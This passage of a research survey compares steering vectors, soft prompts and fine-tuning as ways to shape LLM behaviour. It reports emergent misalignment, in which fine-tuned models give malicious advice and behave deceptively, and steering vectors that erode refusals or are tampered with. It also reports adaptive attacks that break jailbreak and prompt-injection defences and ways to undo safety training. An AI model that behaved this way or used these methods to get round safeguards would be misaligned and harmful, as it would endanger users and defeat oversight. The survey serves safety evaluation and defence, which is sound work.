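The choice of which tokens to steer matters much more. Herbster and colleagues gave Llama a system prompt telling it to deflect, which lowered its honesty score to 24 out of 100. Steering all tokens with the fixed vector raised the score to 75, while steering only the generated tokens, with the same vector, layer and strength, raised it to 38. Two research groups could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same vector if they steered different tokens. Herbster and colleagues also searched every layer for the best setting, whereas Hao, Panda and colleagues chose their setting from multiple-choice tests.

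How a study counts lost ability can also change its conclusions. Fierro and Roger judge a method by how much control it gives before general ability suffers. By that standard, the fixed vector and the target method would do badly on Llama, where they lost about 13 and 16 points on MMLU. The mirror method would still do well, because it gained 22 points of honesty on MASK and lost about three points on MMLU.

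Finally, the behaviours require different things of the model. In the honesty tests, the model usually knows the truth and has an instruction or incentive to hide it, so steering has to select between two things the model can already do. To refuse a harmful request disguised as mathematics, the model has to notice what kind of request it is. Resisting a user who pushes back may also be hard to steer, because *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no usable direction for giving in to pushback. It also cites a study in which steering against sycophancy worked only in a few attention heads in the middle layers.

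These explanations are partly guesswork, because no study has run the honesty vector on Fierro and Roger's tests or weight steering on MASK, *Among Us* and AuditBench.

### When fine-tuning generalises too far

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour outside the training task. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that models trained to write insecure code gave malicious advice and behaved deceptively in conversations unrelated to programming, an effect known as emergent misalignment. A developer who fine-tunes on data with a hidden flaw in one area may therefore damage the model's behaviour in many others.

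The spread follows a fairly regular pattern. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe advice in one domain, such as medicine, and measured how often they gave unsafe advice in others, such as cooking. They did the same for sycophancy. If p is the rate of the behaviour in the training domain and q the rate in a new one, then:

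Φ⁻¹(q) ≈ a + bΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes 1 and 98% becomes 2. In an invented example with a = −1 and b = 0.8, a rate of 50% unsafe answers in the training domain corresponds to −1, or 16%, in the new domain. A training-domain rate of 84% corresponds to −0.2, or 42%, and a rate of 98% corresponds to 0.6, or 73%.

Each pair of domains has its own line, and models of different sizes and families lie close to it. A line fitted to all but one model explained a median of 67% of the variation in the remaining model for unsafe advice, and 94% for sycophancy.

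LoRA and other common ways to restrain training made little difference to the slope b. On Qwen2.5 14B, changing the LoRA rank or adding weight decay, which discourages large weights, shifted b by at most 0.13. These settings could reduce the spread, but mostly because the model also learned less in the training domain. This counts against the suggestion from the soft-prompt experiments that full fine-tuning transfers badly because it trains too many parameters.

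Which layers were changed mattered more. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the last three layers of the same model, the slope for unsafe advice was lower than with full fine-tuning in all ten domain pairs, by a median of 0.28. Sycophancy was about as common in new domains as in the training domain, and the choice of layers made almost no difference.

The study tested two behaviours, both undesirable, so it doesn't show that desirable ones spread in the same way. If they do, training a model on honest answers in one domain could make it more honest in others. Training only the first three layers might help, since it sometimes gave a steeper slope than full fine-tuning.

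Mukherjee and colleagues also tried steering vectors computed from a model with the unsafe behaviour. Steering at the middle layers produced the most unsafe advice, but the slope showed no consistent trend with depth. The best layer for steering is therefore a poor guide to which layers a developer should fine-tune.

### Steering vectors can spread misbehaviour too

Steering can cause emergent misalignment without changing a model's weights. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on insecure code and ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the same 6,000 programming requests. Their steering vector is the average difference between the two versions' activations. They added it to the original model's activations at several layers while the model read the prompt and wrote the first few tokens.

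They then gave the models harmful requests from two benchmarks, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI, and measured how often the models gave a harmful and coherent answer. The original models did so less than 5% of the time.

| Model | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 21.7% | 57.5% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
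| Gemma 3 12B | 1.9% | 11.2% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.6% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

Steering gave the higher rate of misbehaviour on all six models tested, including two smaller Qwen models. Vectors from a model fine-tuned on secure code had no comparable effect, so the misbehaviour comes from what the fine-tuning taught, not from steering itself. Vectors from models trained on bad medical, financial or sporting advice also caused misbehaviour.

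Cao and colleagues conclude that steering poses the more severe risk, but they did not compare it with fine-tuning at equal strength. A strength of 1 corresponds to the average shift that fine-tuning produced, and the table uses 3. When they varied the strength on Qwen3.5 27B, the rate was 0.3% at 1, 37.4% at 2.5 and 12.8% at 3. At 5 it was zero, because almost none of the answers were coherent. The rate at 3 is lower than the fine-tuned model's rate in the table, so the ranking depends on the settings.

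The benchmarks also consist of openly harmful requests, so they measure whether the model stops refusing. They do not test whether it misbehaves when the user asks for nothing harmful, which is the striking feature of emergent misalignment. The results are still a warning to anyone who extracts a steering vector from a fine-tuned model, since the vector can carry over a fault the developer never looked for.

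### Repairing a misaligned model

If fine-tuning has damaged a model, the developer can train it again or steer it. Gulati and Raval (2026) compared the two on Gemma 3 4B in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*. They first trained the model on pictures of faces paired with racist answers. On ordinary questions about unrelated pictures, its misalignment score rose from 1.4 to 70.7 out of 100. On text-only questions it reached 41.2, so a developer who tested only with text would have underestimated the damage.

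Fine-tuning on about 2,000 harmless examples from another domain brought the score for picture questions down to 40.8, compared with 50.4 for the best steering vector. Steering was also sensitive to the settings, and applying the same strength five layers later left the score at 69.1. Fine-tuning was the better repair, but it removed less than half of the damage. These scores are for the worst of three answers to each question, so both repairs look weaker than they would with an average.

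Herbster and colleagues tested their honesty vector on a Llama model that had become misaligned through training on risky financial advice. The vector raised honesty on MASK from 46.2% to between 74.6% and 79.4%, well above the 56.3% the model scored before that training. It only partly repaired answers to general questions, which it was not built to address. The share of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to between 20.8% and 24.2%, compared with zero before the training. They computed the vector from the original model, which is convenient for a developer who has a trusted earlier version.

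Weight steering, a third option, also gave only a partial repair. Fierro and Roger used it to reduce the sycophancy and failures to refuse that fine-tuning on a task had introduced, while keeping the improvement on the task.

No one seems to have tested whether soft prompts spread misbehaviour in this way. A soft prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged, but so does steering, and Cao and colleagues cite work in which narrow harmful examples in the prompt made a model broadly misaligned. A developer who trains a soft prompt should therefore check its effect on unrelated tasks, as they would after fine-tuning.

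## Testing the behaviour against adaptive attackers

A behaviour that survives when users reword requests or bring new tasks can still fail against a single determined attacker who is trying to break it.

### Why known attacks overstate security

Researchers often test a defence on a published collection of attacks that worked on earlier models. Nobody designed these attacks for the defence under test, and its developers may have trained it on similar ones. A low attack success rate then shows mainly that the defence stops known attacks.

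Defences that do well in their developers' own tests can still fail against attacks tuned to them. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) chose and tuned an attack for each of 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had near-zero attack success in their developers' tests. The tuned attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against ten of the defences and 71% of the time against PIGuard, a detector. They also bypassed Data Sentinel, another detector, in every case, and the model then did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy.

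More than 500 people also attacked some of the defences in an online competition. On a subset of scenarios that both attacked, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the people collectively succeeded every time. A failed automated attack is therefore weak evidence that a defence is secure.

An attacker who learns nothing between attempts can still succeed by trying many times. If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 attempts and 95% for 300. Real attempts are not independent, and some requests may never get through. But an adaptive attacker also learns from failures, which makes later attempts more likely to succeed.

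### What a fair test specifies

For a test to be fair, evaluators have to state what the attacker can see. Some attackers have the weights and can compute gradients, some see only the probabilities of the next token, and others see only the finished answer. Attackers also do better when they know how the defence works. MELON, one of the 12 defences, runs the model a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the model makes the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when attackers did not know about this procedure and 95% when they did.

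In the gradient-based test of the soft tokens against prompt injection, the attacker could compute gradients through the whole model but could change only the text of the injection. Other attackers might be able to supply an image, choose embeddings directly or edit the weights.

The test also needs to set the attacker's budget, in queries or computing time. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers a large one because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. They argue that a defence that a cluster of graphics processors can break within a day isn't secure in the way that cryptography is. When comparing two imperfect defences, however, the effort needed to break each one is informative. If attacks eventually succeed 95% of the time against both, the defences look equal, even if one fails after ten attempts and the other after 10,000. It is more useful to report the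 success rate at several budgets.

Attackers should put the same effort into breaking each defence. Running the same attack program on each doesn't guarantee this, because the program may suit one defence better than another. For a steering vector, the attacker should compute gradients with the vector applied, since otherwise the attack targets a different model. Nasr and colleagues followed each defence's original test procedure, so they warn against using their success rates to rank the defences.

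The tester should also run harmless requests with the same settings, because a model that refuses everything will resist every jailbreak. Successful attacks should be checked by hand, as Nasr and colleagues did for all of theirs, because optimised text can cause errors in an automated judge as well as in the model.

### How fine-tuned defences have fared

*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) showed that weight-level alignment was already failing against adapted attacks. Later defences added training specifically to resist attacks. Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including three of this kind.

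| Fine-tuned defence | Type of attack | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit Breakers | Jailbreak | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Every case tested |
| Meta-SecAlign | Prompt injection | 96% |

The fixed attacks in the same tool-use benchmark had a reported success rate of 2% against Meta-SecAlign. Nasr and colleagues attribute the failures to training on attacks prepared in advance. In earlier work on image classifiers, training produced meaningful robustness only when it kept generating new attacks against the current model, and only against the kinds of attack it used.

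In 2026, Meta-SecAlign failed again on a newer model, but the training methods from *SecOPD* and *SecPO* stopped most adaptive attacks. However, each training method's developers ran the tests themselves, and the 12 broken defences had also looked good in their developers' tests.

A frozen model with an optimised prompt did no better. Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO) uses gradients to find a written prompt that blocks jailbreaks, so it is similar to a soft prompt. Two kinds of adaptive attack succeeded against it 96% and 98% of the time. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the attacks that worked with defensive prompts like this one and those that worked without them. This isn't a direct test of soft prompts, which can do more than written ones, but it is a reason for caution about using them to block jailbreaks.

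The claim that steering is "as good as fine-tuning" is therefore of little use without details of the fine-tuned defence, the attack and the budget. If attacks succeed 96% of the time against both methods, the two are equally good but neither offers much protection. Equal results at this level are also weak evidence about which method is better, because both rates are close to the maximum. Differences can appear with weaker attacks. On the Llama models, fine-tuning stopped far more gradient-based injections than soft tokens did, which matters if most attackers have limited time or skill.

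### What steering does to the safeguards already in a model

Developers usually add a steering vector to a model that has already had safety training. A vector meant to change only the model's style or helpfulness can also make the model easier to jailbreak.

Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, audited six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They computed vectors from multiple-choice questions about traits such as sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, then gave the steered models 100 harmful requests. Without a jailbreak, steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points. When combined with two simple template attacks, steering often raised the rate by more than 30 points for some behaviours, and by as much as 57. Other vectors lowered it by up to 50 points.

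A trait's meaning didn't always predict whether its vector would make jailbreaks easier or harder. For example, a vector for coordinating with other AI systems made models harder to jailbreak. Li and colleagues computed a refusal direction by subtracting average activations on harmless requests from those on harmful ones. On five of the six models, how closely a vector lined up with this direction correlated with its effect on the jailbreak success rate at −0.92 or stronger, so vectors pointing away from refusal raised the success rate. The smallest model, Qwen2.5 3B, showed no such relationship.

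Larger Qwen models were generally more affected. Under one attack, the average absolute change in success rate grew from 3.3 points on the 3B model to 17.9 on the 32B model. Under the other, it was 1.4 points on the 3B model, a peak of 20.6 on the 14B model and 12.7 on the 32B model.

An obvious repair is to remove the part of the vector that lies along the refusal direction. If r is the refusal direction with length 1, the repaired vector is:

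v′ = v − (v·r)r

On the models above 3B parameters, this typically reduced the change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. Overlap with r therefore predicts the danger well but causes only part of it. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal depends on more than one direction and that later layers may restore what the repair removed.

Their attacks were fixed, but *Steering Externalities* (Xiong, He and colleagues, 2026) found similar harm with adaptive ones. The paper considers a provider who steers a model for harmless reasons and an attacker who can only send text and read the replies. One of its steering vectors, built entirely from harmless instructions, makes the model more willing to comply. On Llama 3 8B, this vector cut refusals of harmless requests from 2% to 0%, but it also raised the success rate of openly harmful requests from 2% to 38.5%.

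A vector that made models answer in JSON, a structured data format, also weakened refusals. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, but also raised the success rate of openly harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. An adaptive attack on the same model succeeded 77% of the time without steering, about 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. Under two other attacks, the increases were smaller, at 4 to 14 points, or only 2 to 7 of the 50 requests.

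Xiong and colleagues attribute this to the first few words of the answer. Safety training often works by making the model begin with a refusal, which the rest of the answer then follows. A vector that favours an agreeable opening, or the opening of a JSON record, makes a refusal less likely. They found that steering changed the next-token probabilities most in the first few tokens.

### Why a test on plain harmful requests can miss the damage

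Xiong and colleagues also describe refusal with a simple model. Suppose the model refuses when the score w·h is above zero, where h is an activation and w is a fixed direction. Steering changes the score to:

w·(h + αv) = w·h + α(w·v)

Every request therefore gets the same shift, α(w·v). For example, a developer who wants the model to stop refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous might use a vector that shifts the score by −2.

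| Request | Score before | Score after | Result after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 3 | 1 | Refuses |
| Harmful request with a jailbreak | 1 | −1 | Answers |
| Harmless question that sounds dangerous | 1 | −1 | Answers |

The jailbreak had the same score as the harmless question, so no fixed shift could separate them. A developer who tested only the plain harmful request and the harmless question would miss this and conclude that the vector worked perfectly.

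*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) used five steering methods to reduce unnecessary refusals in four models with up to eight billion parameters, and found that steering weakened safety more when jailbreaks were added to harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the safety score for plain harmful requests fell from 97% without steering to 87% at worst. With jailbreaks, it fell from 55% to between 25% and 36%. Steering mostly preserved general knowledge and arithmetic, so an ordinary test of side effects would not have revealed the problem.

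Precautions meant to preserve refusals didn't prevent this. The results above come from versions that included refusals of harmful requests in the training data or, in one method, removed the overlap with genuine refusal. Versions without these precautions gave similar results. As in the invented example, the activations for jailbroken requests were much closer to those for harmless requests than the activations for plain harmful requests were. Goyal and Daumé used 25 fixed jailbreak prompts, so an attacker who adapts to the steered model might succeed more often.

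These three studies show that a developer can't assume a safety result for the original model also holds for the steered one. They don't show that steering is more dangerous than fine-tuning, because none of them fine-tuned a model for the same harmless purpose and compared the damage. Xiong and colleagues recommend attacking the steered model before release, and again whenever the vector, its strength or the layer changes. In a preliminary test, they reduced the harm by including harmful requests in the data used to compute the vector.

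Steering vectors from outside suppliers may also have been tampered with. Aidakhmetov, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026) made tampered vectors that let 20% to 55% of harmful requests succeed while the advertised effect still looked normal (*Steering Vectors are an Adversarial Attack Surface*).

### When the vector is itself the defence

A vector can also push towards refusal. In the simple model above, a shift of +2 would turn a score of −1 into a refusal, whether the prompt is a jailbreak or a harmless question. An attacker could still look for a jailbreak that scores below −2. A stronger vector makes that search harder but causes more unnecessary refusals.

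In the audit by Li and colleagues, a steering vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed towards refusal and lowered the attack success rate, but it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. It would be a strange defence anyway, because it promotes an unwanted attitude.

An attacker can also look for text that cancels the vector. Hao and colleagues' vectors worked on multiple-choice questions but hardly worked on realistic ones. On the multiple-choice questions, they used an optimisation algorithm to find inputs that reversed the steered answer. They give only four examples and no success rate. The inputs looked unnatural, and Hao and colleagues consider them unlikely to occur by chance, but an attacker could search for them deliberately. A filter for strange text might catch these inputs, though an attacker who knew about the filter would look for more natural ones.

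Steering vectors resist direct instructions better than they resist optimised text, at least for simple concepts. Bao and colleagues used another model to add requirements to test prompts, telling the steered model to suppress the concept it was meant to express. Written steering prompts were the easiest to override. Vectors applied to every token at full strength were the hardest, but they also ruined arithmetic. Reducing their strength to 80% or 50% preserved more ability but made the steering easier to suppress. PrOSV, which steers only four tokens of the prompt, gave a better balance between preserving ability and resisting suppression.

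The advantage over written prompts makes sense, because a user can't directly contradict a vector the way they can an instruction. Herbster and colleagues' honesty vector also kept much of its effect when a system prompt told the model to deflect. But both this test and that of Bao and colleagues used instructions written in advance, and Bao and colleagues tested concepts such as a bridge rather than refusals. No study seems to have tested a protective steering vector and a fine-tuned defence against the same adaptive attacks.

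### Using soft prompts to measure what a model can still do

The same optimisation that trains a protective soft prompt can train an attacking one. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes using this to measure how close a model is to a behaviour. The tester trains soft prompts of different lengths to bring the behaviour out. If L(n) is the error that remains with n soft tokens and T is the highest error that counts as success, the distance to the behaviour is:

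C = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ T

A behaviour is very easy to reach if one soft token is enough to produce it, but the model may lack the necessary skill if hundreds fail. Small Pythia models needed only about four soft tokens to repeat a one-token string almost perfectly. On chess, they kept improving as the number of soft tokens increased to several hundred, but still struggled to produce legal moves.

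Nordby applied the method to TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, to see how much of its chat training a soft prompt could undo. Nordby trained the prompt to make the chat version predict ordinary web text, as the pretrained version does. The table gives the prediction error of both versions, each with its own soft prompt.

| Soft tokens | Pretrained version | Chat version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
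| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

With 64 tokens, the difference shrank by about two thirds, and 16 tokens did nearly as well. The chat version kept some of its conversational habits but complied more readily with questionable requests. This experiment reversed chat training in general and did not target refusals, so it is only an indirect measure of jailbreaking. Still, it supports the view that fine-tuning often suppresses behaviour without removing it.

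A soft prompt is a demanding test because every sequence of n real tokens is also a possible soft prompt of length n. If no soft prompt of that length could produce a behaviour, no text of the same length in the same position could either. But training may miss the best soft prompt. Nordby found that results depended on the training settings, and limited computing power stopped many runs while they were still improving. A failed search is therefore weak evidence of safety. If a search succeeds, the model can still produce the behaviour, but typed text may not be able to bring it out.

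The method could also compare fine-tuned alignment with steering. A tester would train attacking soft prompts against each defended model, with the defence active and the same training budget. If a one-token soft prompt makes the steered model give a forbidden answer, while the fine-tuned model needs 20 tokens, both defences have failed, but fine-tuning made the behaviour harder to elicit. The token counts would be more informative than two success rates close to 100%.

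### Three attackers with different access

The methods fail in different ways depending on what an attacker can reach. The table summarises the evidence for each combination.

| Attacker's access | Soft prompt or prefix | Steering vector | Optimised image | Fine-tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes text only | Often fails against optimised injections | Optimised text can reverse it, but no success rates | Little evidence | Often fails; two newer methods did better in their developers' tests |
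| Supplies embeddings or images | No strong test | No strong test | Small tests only | Fails against optimised images |
| Removes added parts or retrains the model | Fails immediately | Fails immediately | Fails immediately | Fails after retraining |

Most outsiders can attack a model only through text, which they either enter as users or plant in something the model will read. Fine-tuned alignment has the best results against these attacks, but only for particular models and training methods. Such attackers may still have a copy of the weights and use its gradients to design the text. Developers protecting an openly released model should therefore assume that the attacker has seen everything, including the soft prompt or vector.

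An attacker who can supply embeddings has far more freedom than one who can only type text. Few services accept embeddings from users, but many accept images, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that optimised images defeat fine-tuned alignment. A protective steering vector may fail too, since an image that can reproduce a vector's effect could presumably also counteract one. A protective soft prompt has a similar problem, because the model's attention is divided between it and the attacker's vectors.

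An attacker who controls the software can leave out a soft prompt, steering vector or image. Undoing fine-tuned alignment takes retraining, but sometimes very little. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues in which fine-tuning on a small number of malicious examples undid safety training. Fine-tuning on ordinary, useful data also weakened safety training, so a well-meaning customer can weaken it by accident.

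In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) used LoRA to train models to notice when someone had added a steering vector to their activations. Half of the training data consisted of ordinary instructions, included to preserve the models' general abilities. None of the data had anything to do with harmful requests. As a side effect of the training, the share of harmful requests that Qwen2.5 32B complied with, without any steering, rose from 1% to 23%.

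The trained model detected 95.5% of the added vectors, but this didn't help it resist them. When Fonseca Rivera and Africa added a vector that encouraged compliance, the trained model complied with harmful requests 32 to 36 percentage points more often than the original model at every strength they tested. An attacker who can both retrain and steer a model therefore benefits from doing both.

Steering can be harder to remove than fine-tuned alignment when a provider lets customers fine-tune a model but runs the result on its own machines. The customer's training may weaken refusals in the weights, or cause emergent misalignment, but the customer can't delete a vector or soft prompt that the provider adds on every call. The provider would still have to test, on each customer's model, whether the steering works after the weights have changed.

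## Combining steering with training, or moving it into the weights

Developers can also combine steering with fine-tuning. They can prompt a model to produce a behaviour and then train its weights so that it behaves the same way without the prompt, or they can train the weights and a steering vector to work together.

### Training the weights to do without a prompt

Context distillation starts from a prompt that already makes the model behave well. The developer computes the model's predictions with the prompt in place, then fine-tunes the model to make the same predictions without it. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced the method for a prompt of fourteen conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. The prompt used up context and computation on every call. If C is the prompt, X some text, p₀ the original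 model and p the model in training, the loss is:

KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p(X))

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and is zero when they are equal. Fine-tuning directly on the fourteen conversations would have a different effect. For example, a model prompted with the numbers 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but a model fine-tuned on that list does not predict 64 at the start of its next text.

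The distilled model did about as well as the prompted one on many of the tests, including toxicity. People who chatted with both preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, so distillation may have made the model slightly worse.

Newer versions train the model on its own answers. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, have a student model answer without the prompt, while a frozen teacher that sees the prompt gives its own probabilities for each token of that answer. Training minimises the average over the tokens of:

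KL(student's probabilities ‖ teacher's probabilities)

Suppose the student begins its answer to a harmful request with "Sure" 60% of the time and "Sorry" 40% of the time, while the prompted teacher begins with "Sure" 5% of the time and "Sorry" 95%. The divergence at that token is 0.6 ln(0.6/0.05) + 0.4 ln(0.4/0.95), or 1.14. If training lowers the student's rate of "Sure" from 60% to 10%, the divergence falls to 0.02.

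One of their prompts helps a model judge whether a statement breaks safety standards. The table gives accuracy on 500 held-out statements.

| Model | No prompt | With the prompt | Original distillation | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.7% | 69.5% | 83.3% | 83.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.7% | 75.3% | 77.2% | 79.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 69.1% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 78.1% |

The distilled models beat the prompt they learned from, probably because their training also included thousands of statements from the datasets used to test them. The result therefore doesn't show how well distillation works under new conditions. On-policy training seemed to cause less forgetting. When Ye and colleagues distilled the safety prompt into a 3B model, its accuracy on medical questions was about four points higher with on-policy training than with the original method.

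The developer can also distil a prompt into a soft prompt and leave the weights frozen. *Learning a Single Token to Replace Long System Prompts in LLMs* (2025) trains one vector to reproduce the content of a long prompt and its effect on answers. *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026) trains a soft prompt to reproduce the behaviour of a model combined with a separate guard model. It reports good results on kinds of attack absent from training, but warns that the soft prompt inherits weaknesses from both models.

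### Whether the distilled behaviour outlasts the prompt

In the closest test, *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained three models with four to eight billion parameters to adopt eleven personas, such as sarcastic, loving or malicious. A larger teacher model answered questions with a description of the persona in its prompt. Preference training then taught each student to favour those answers over its own. In a second stage, the student wrote about its new character and held conversations with itself, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the resulting text.

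The researchers then added instructions, such as telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self, and used a classifier to check whether the persona was still recognisable. Personas set by a system prompt often disappeared. Steering vectors held up much better than system prompts on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B, but did poorly on Qwen2.5 7B. Fine-tuning had the highest average score. A judge also found the fully trained models more coherent than the steered ones in 78% to 94% of comparisons.

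This is good evidence that a distilled persona holds up better against contrary instructions than a prompted one. But only the trained models learned from a stronger model's answers, which may explain part of the difference. The test also favours training somewhat, because an instruction to stop role-playing directly contradicts a prompt that assigns a role. The personas mostly concern manner, and refusals might not hold up as well.

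Distillation alone was also less durable than the full two-stage procedure. When the first answer in a conversation came from the original model and the user asked for more, the classifier's score for the next answer was 0.66 to 0.84 after distillation and 0.86 to 0.95 after both stages. A developer who distils a prompt should therefore test the model on conversations that have already gone wrong, and probably train it on them too.

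For refusals, Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation*, used one prompt for harmful requests and another for harmless ones. They chose the prompt for harmful requests from 30 candidates by counting how often each turned the frozen model's unsafe answers into safe ones. Prompts that corrected more answers also produced safer models after training, so developers can screen prompts with little compute before training.

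On Qwen3 8B, on-policy distillation cut the success rate of PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt in response to the model's answers, from 29.8% to 12.8%. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of the model's own answers did better, at 8.6%. On-policy distillation stopped every attack that supplied the opening words of a harmful answer for the model to continue. But for 61.6% of harmful behaviours, at least one jailbreak from a human-written collection still worked. Refusals of harmless requests on one benchmark rose from 0.5% to 11.3%. Fu and colleagues didn't report how the safety prompt itself would have fared against these attacks, so the results don't show that distilling the prompt made the model more robust than using the prompt would have.

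*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) found that training models on a teacher model's safe responses made them easier to jailbreak. The effects varied across languages absent from training. Removing borderline examples from the data reduced or reversed the damage.

The teacher's advantage can also be a cleaner input. *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues, 2026) trains a model on inputs containing a prompt injection to match the predictions a frozen copy makes without the injection. Training a rank-16 LoRA this way on a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model cut attack success on AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks with software tools, from 39.5% to 1.0%, while success on ordinary tasks fell by one point. SecAlign++, a later version of SecAlign, was equally secure but lost seven points on ordinary tasks. The attacks were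 fixed rather than adaptive.

### Training a model to tolerate steering

A developer who wants to keep a vector switchable can train the weights to reduce its side effects. Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Without Side Effects*, call their method KL-then-steer. They add various steering vectors to Llama 2 7B Chat while it answers ordinary questions, and train a LoRA to minimise:

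KL(steered model's predictions ‖ original model's predictions)

At deployment, the method adds a vector that makes refusal more likely. The model has been trained to tolerate this vector on harmless questions, but the vector still affects jailbreaks, which look very different. The method therefore depends on the tolerance not generalising too far. An attacker who could make a harmful request resemble an ordinary question might escape the vector's effect.

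The table gives the success rates of ordinary jailbreaks and of attacks that supply the start of a harmful answer, along with a helpfulness score out of 10.

| Model | Steering strength | Jailbreaks | Supplied openings | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 20.3% | 92% | 6.53 |
| Original | 0.5 | 19.3% | 86% | 6.05 |
| Trained to tolerate steering | 0.5 | 17.7% | 88% | 6.43 |
| LoRA with preference training | 0 | 14.3% | 78% | 6.43 |
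| Both kinds of training | 0.125 | 13.5% | 76% | 6.30 |

Tolerance training recovered most of the helpfulness lost to steering, but preference training alone gave the same helpfulness with fewer successful jailbreaks. Combining the two and then steering lowered the jailbreak success rate by less than one more percentage point. According to the abstract, the best method prevents 44% of jailbreaks, but the fall from 20.3% to 13.5% is only about a third. Stickland and colleagues conclude that steering is useful on top of LoRA and doesn't replace it, but these figures only weakly support even that conclusion.

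Flexibility is a better reason to use the method. The same trained model also worked with a vector against sycophancy, so a provider could train once and add new vectors as problems appear. The provider could also skip the training and steer only requests that a separate safety classifier flags as suspicious. With this setup, the original model did about as well as the trained model did without a classifier. However, the classifier flagged only about 70% of the attack set and roughly doubled the memory needed. Llama 2 is now an old model, and the experiment seems not to have been repeated on a current one.

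### Steering only during training

In preventative steering, which Runjin Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in *Persona Vectors* (2025), the developer adds a vector to the model's activations during fine-tuning and removes it before deployment. If the fine-tuning data might teach a trait such as sycophancy, the developer uses the persona vector for that trait. As Lambert explains, the weights then don't have to move in that direction to fit the data.

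Suppose a model's sycophancy is 2 on some scale and the training answers show a level of 10. Ordinary fine-tuning changes the weights to add the other 8. If a steering vector adds the 8 during training instead, the weights don't need to change, and sycophancy returns to 2 once the developer removes the vector. If the vector adds only 5, the weights learn the other 3, and the model ends at 5 after the vector is removed. But if the training answers are harmless, at level 2, a vector worth 8 makes the weights learn −8 to compensate, and the model ends at −6. Real training is less exact, but the example shows why the vector's strength has to suit the data.

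In *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, Runjin Chen and Arditi (2025) examined the method's side effects on harmless data and tested it while teaching a model new facts. They favoured it because it preserved general knowledge. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (2025) later found that it helped models learn facts. Accuracy rose from 42.5% at strength 1 to 48.9% at strength 5, possibly because the vector prevented overfitting.

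Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) found less reassuring results when they tested safety in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They fine-tuned three models on data showing either sycophancy or hallucination (invented facts). Training without the vector raised trait scores from 4–34% to 89–100%. The table shows the effects of a vector of strength 3, with attack success measured on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests.

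| Trait and model | Trait score with the vector | Attack success, no vector | Attack success with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, Llama 3.1 8B | 27.9% | 8.2% | 11.9% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 7B | 59.8% | 20% | 14% |
| Sycophancy, Qwen2.5 14B | 76.4% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucination, Llama 3.1 8B | 94.6% | 61.0% | 22.0% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 7B | 77.3% | 72.3% | 4.4% |
| Hallucination, Qwen2.5 14B | 70.0% | 91.2% | 6.3% |

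The vector only partly prevented the traits, and the hallucination vector changed refusals far more than hallucination. Much of that change may be repair, since fine-tuning on the hallucination data seems to have damaged refusals. Relying on this effect would still be a mistake, because with the sycophancy vector, Qwen2.5 14B complied with 59% of unsafe requests on another benchmark, up from 42%, while its HarmBench result didn't change. General knowledge scores varied by at most 2.1 points in any series of tests, so those scores would not have revealed the changes in refusals. Each result comes from a single training run, and the attacks were not adaptive.

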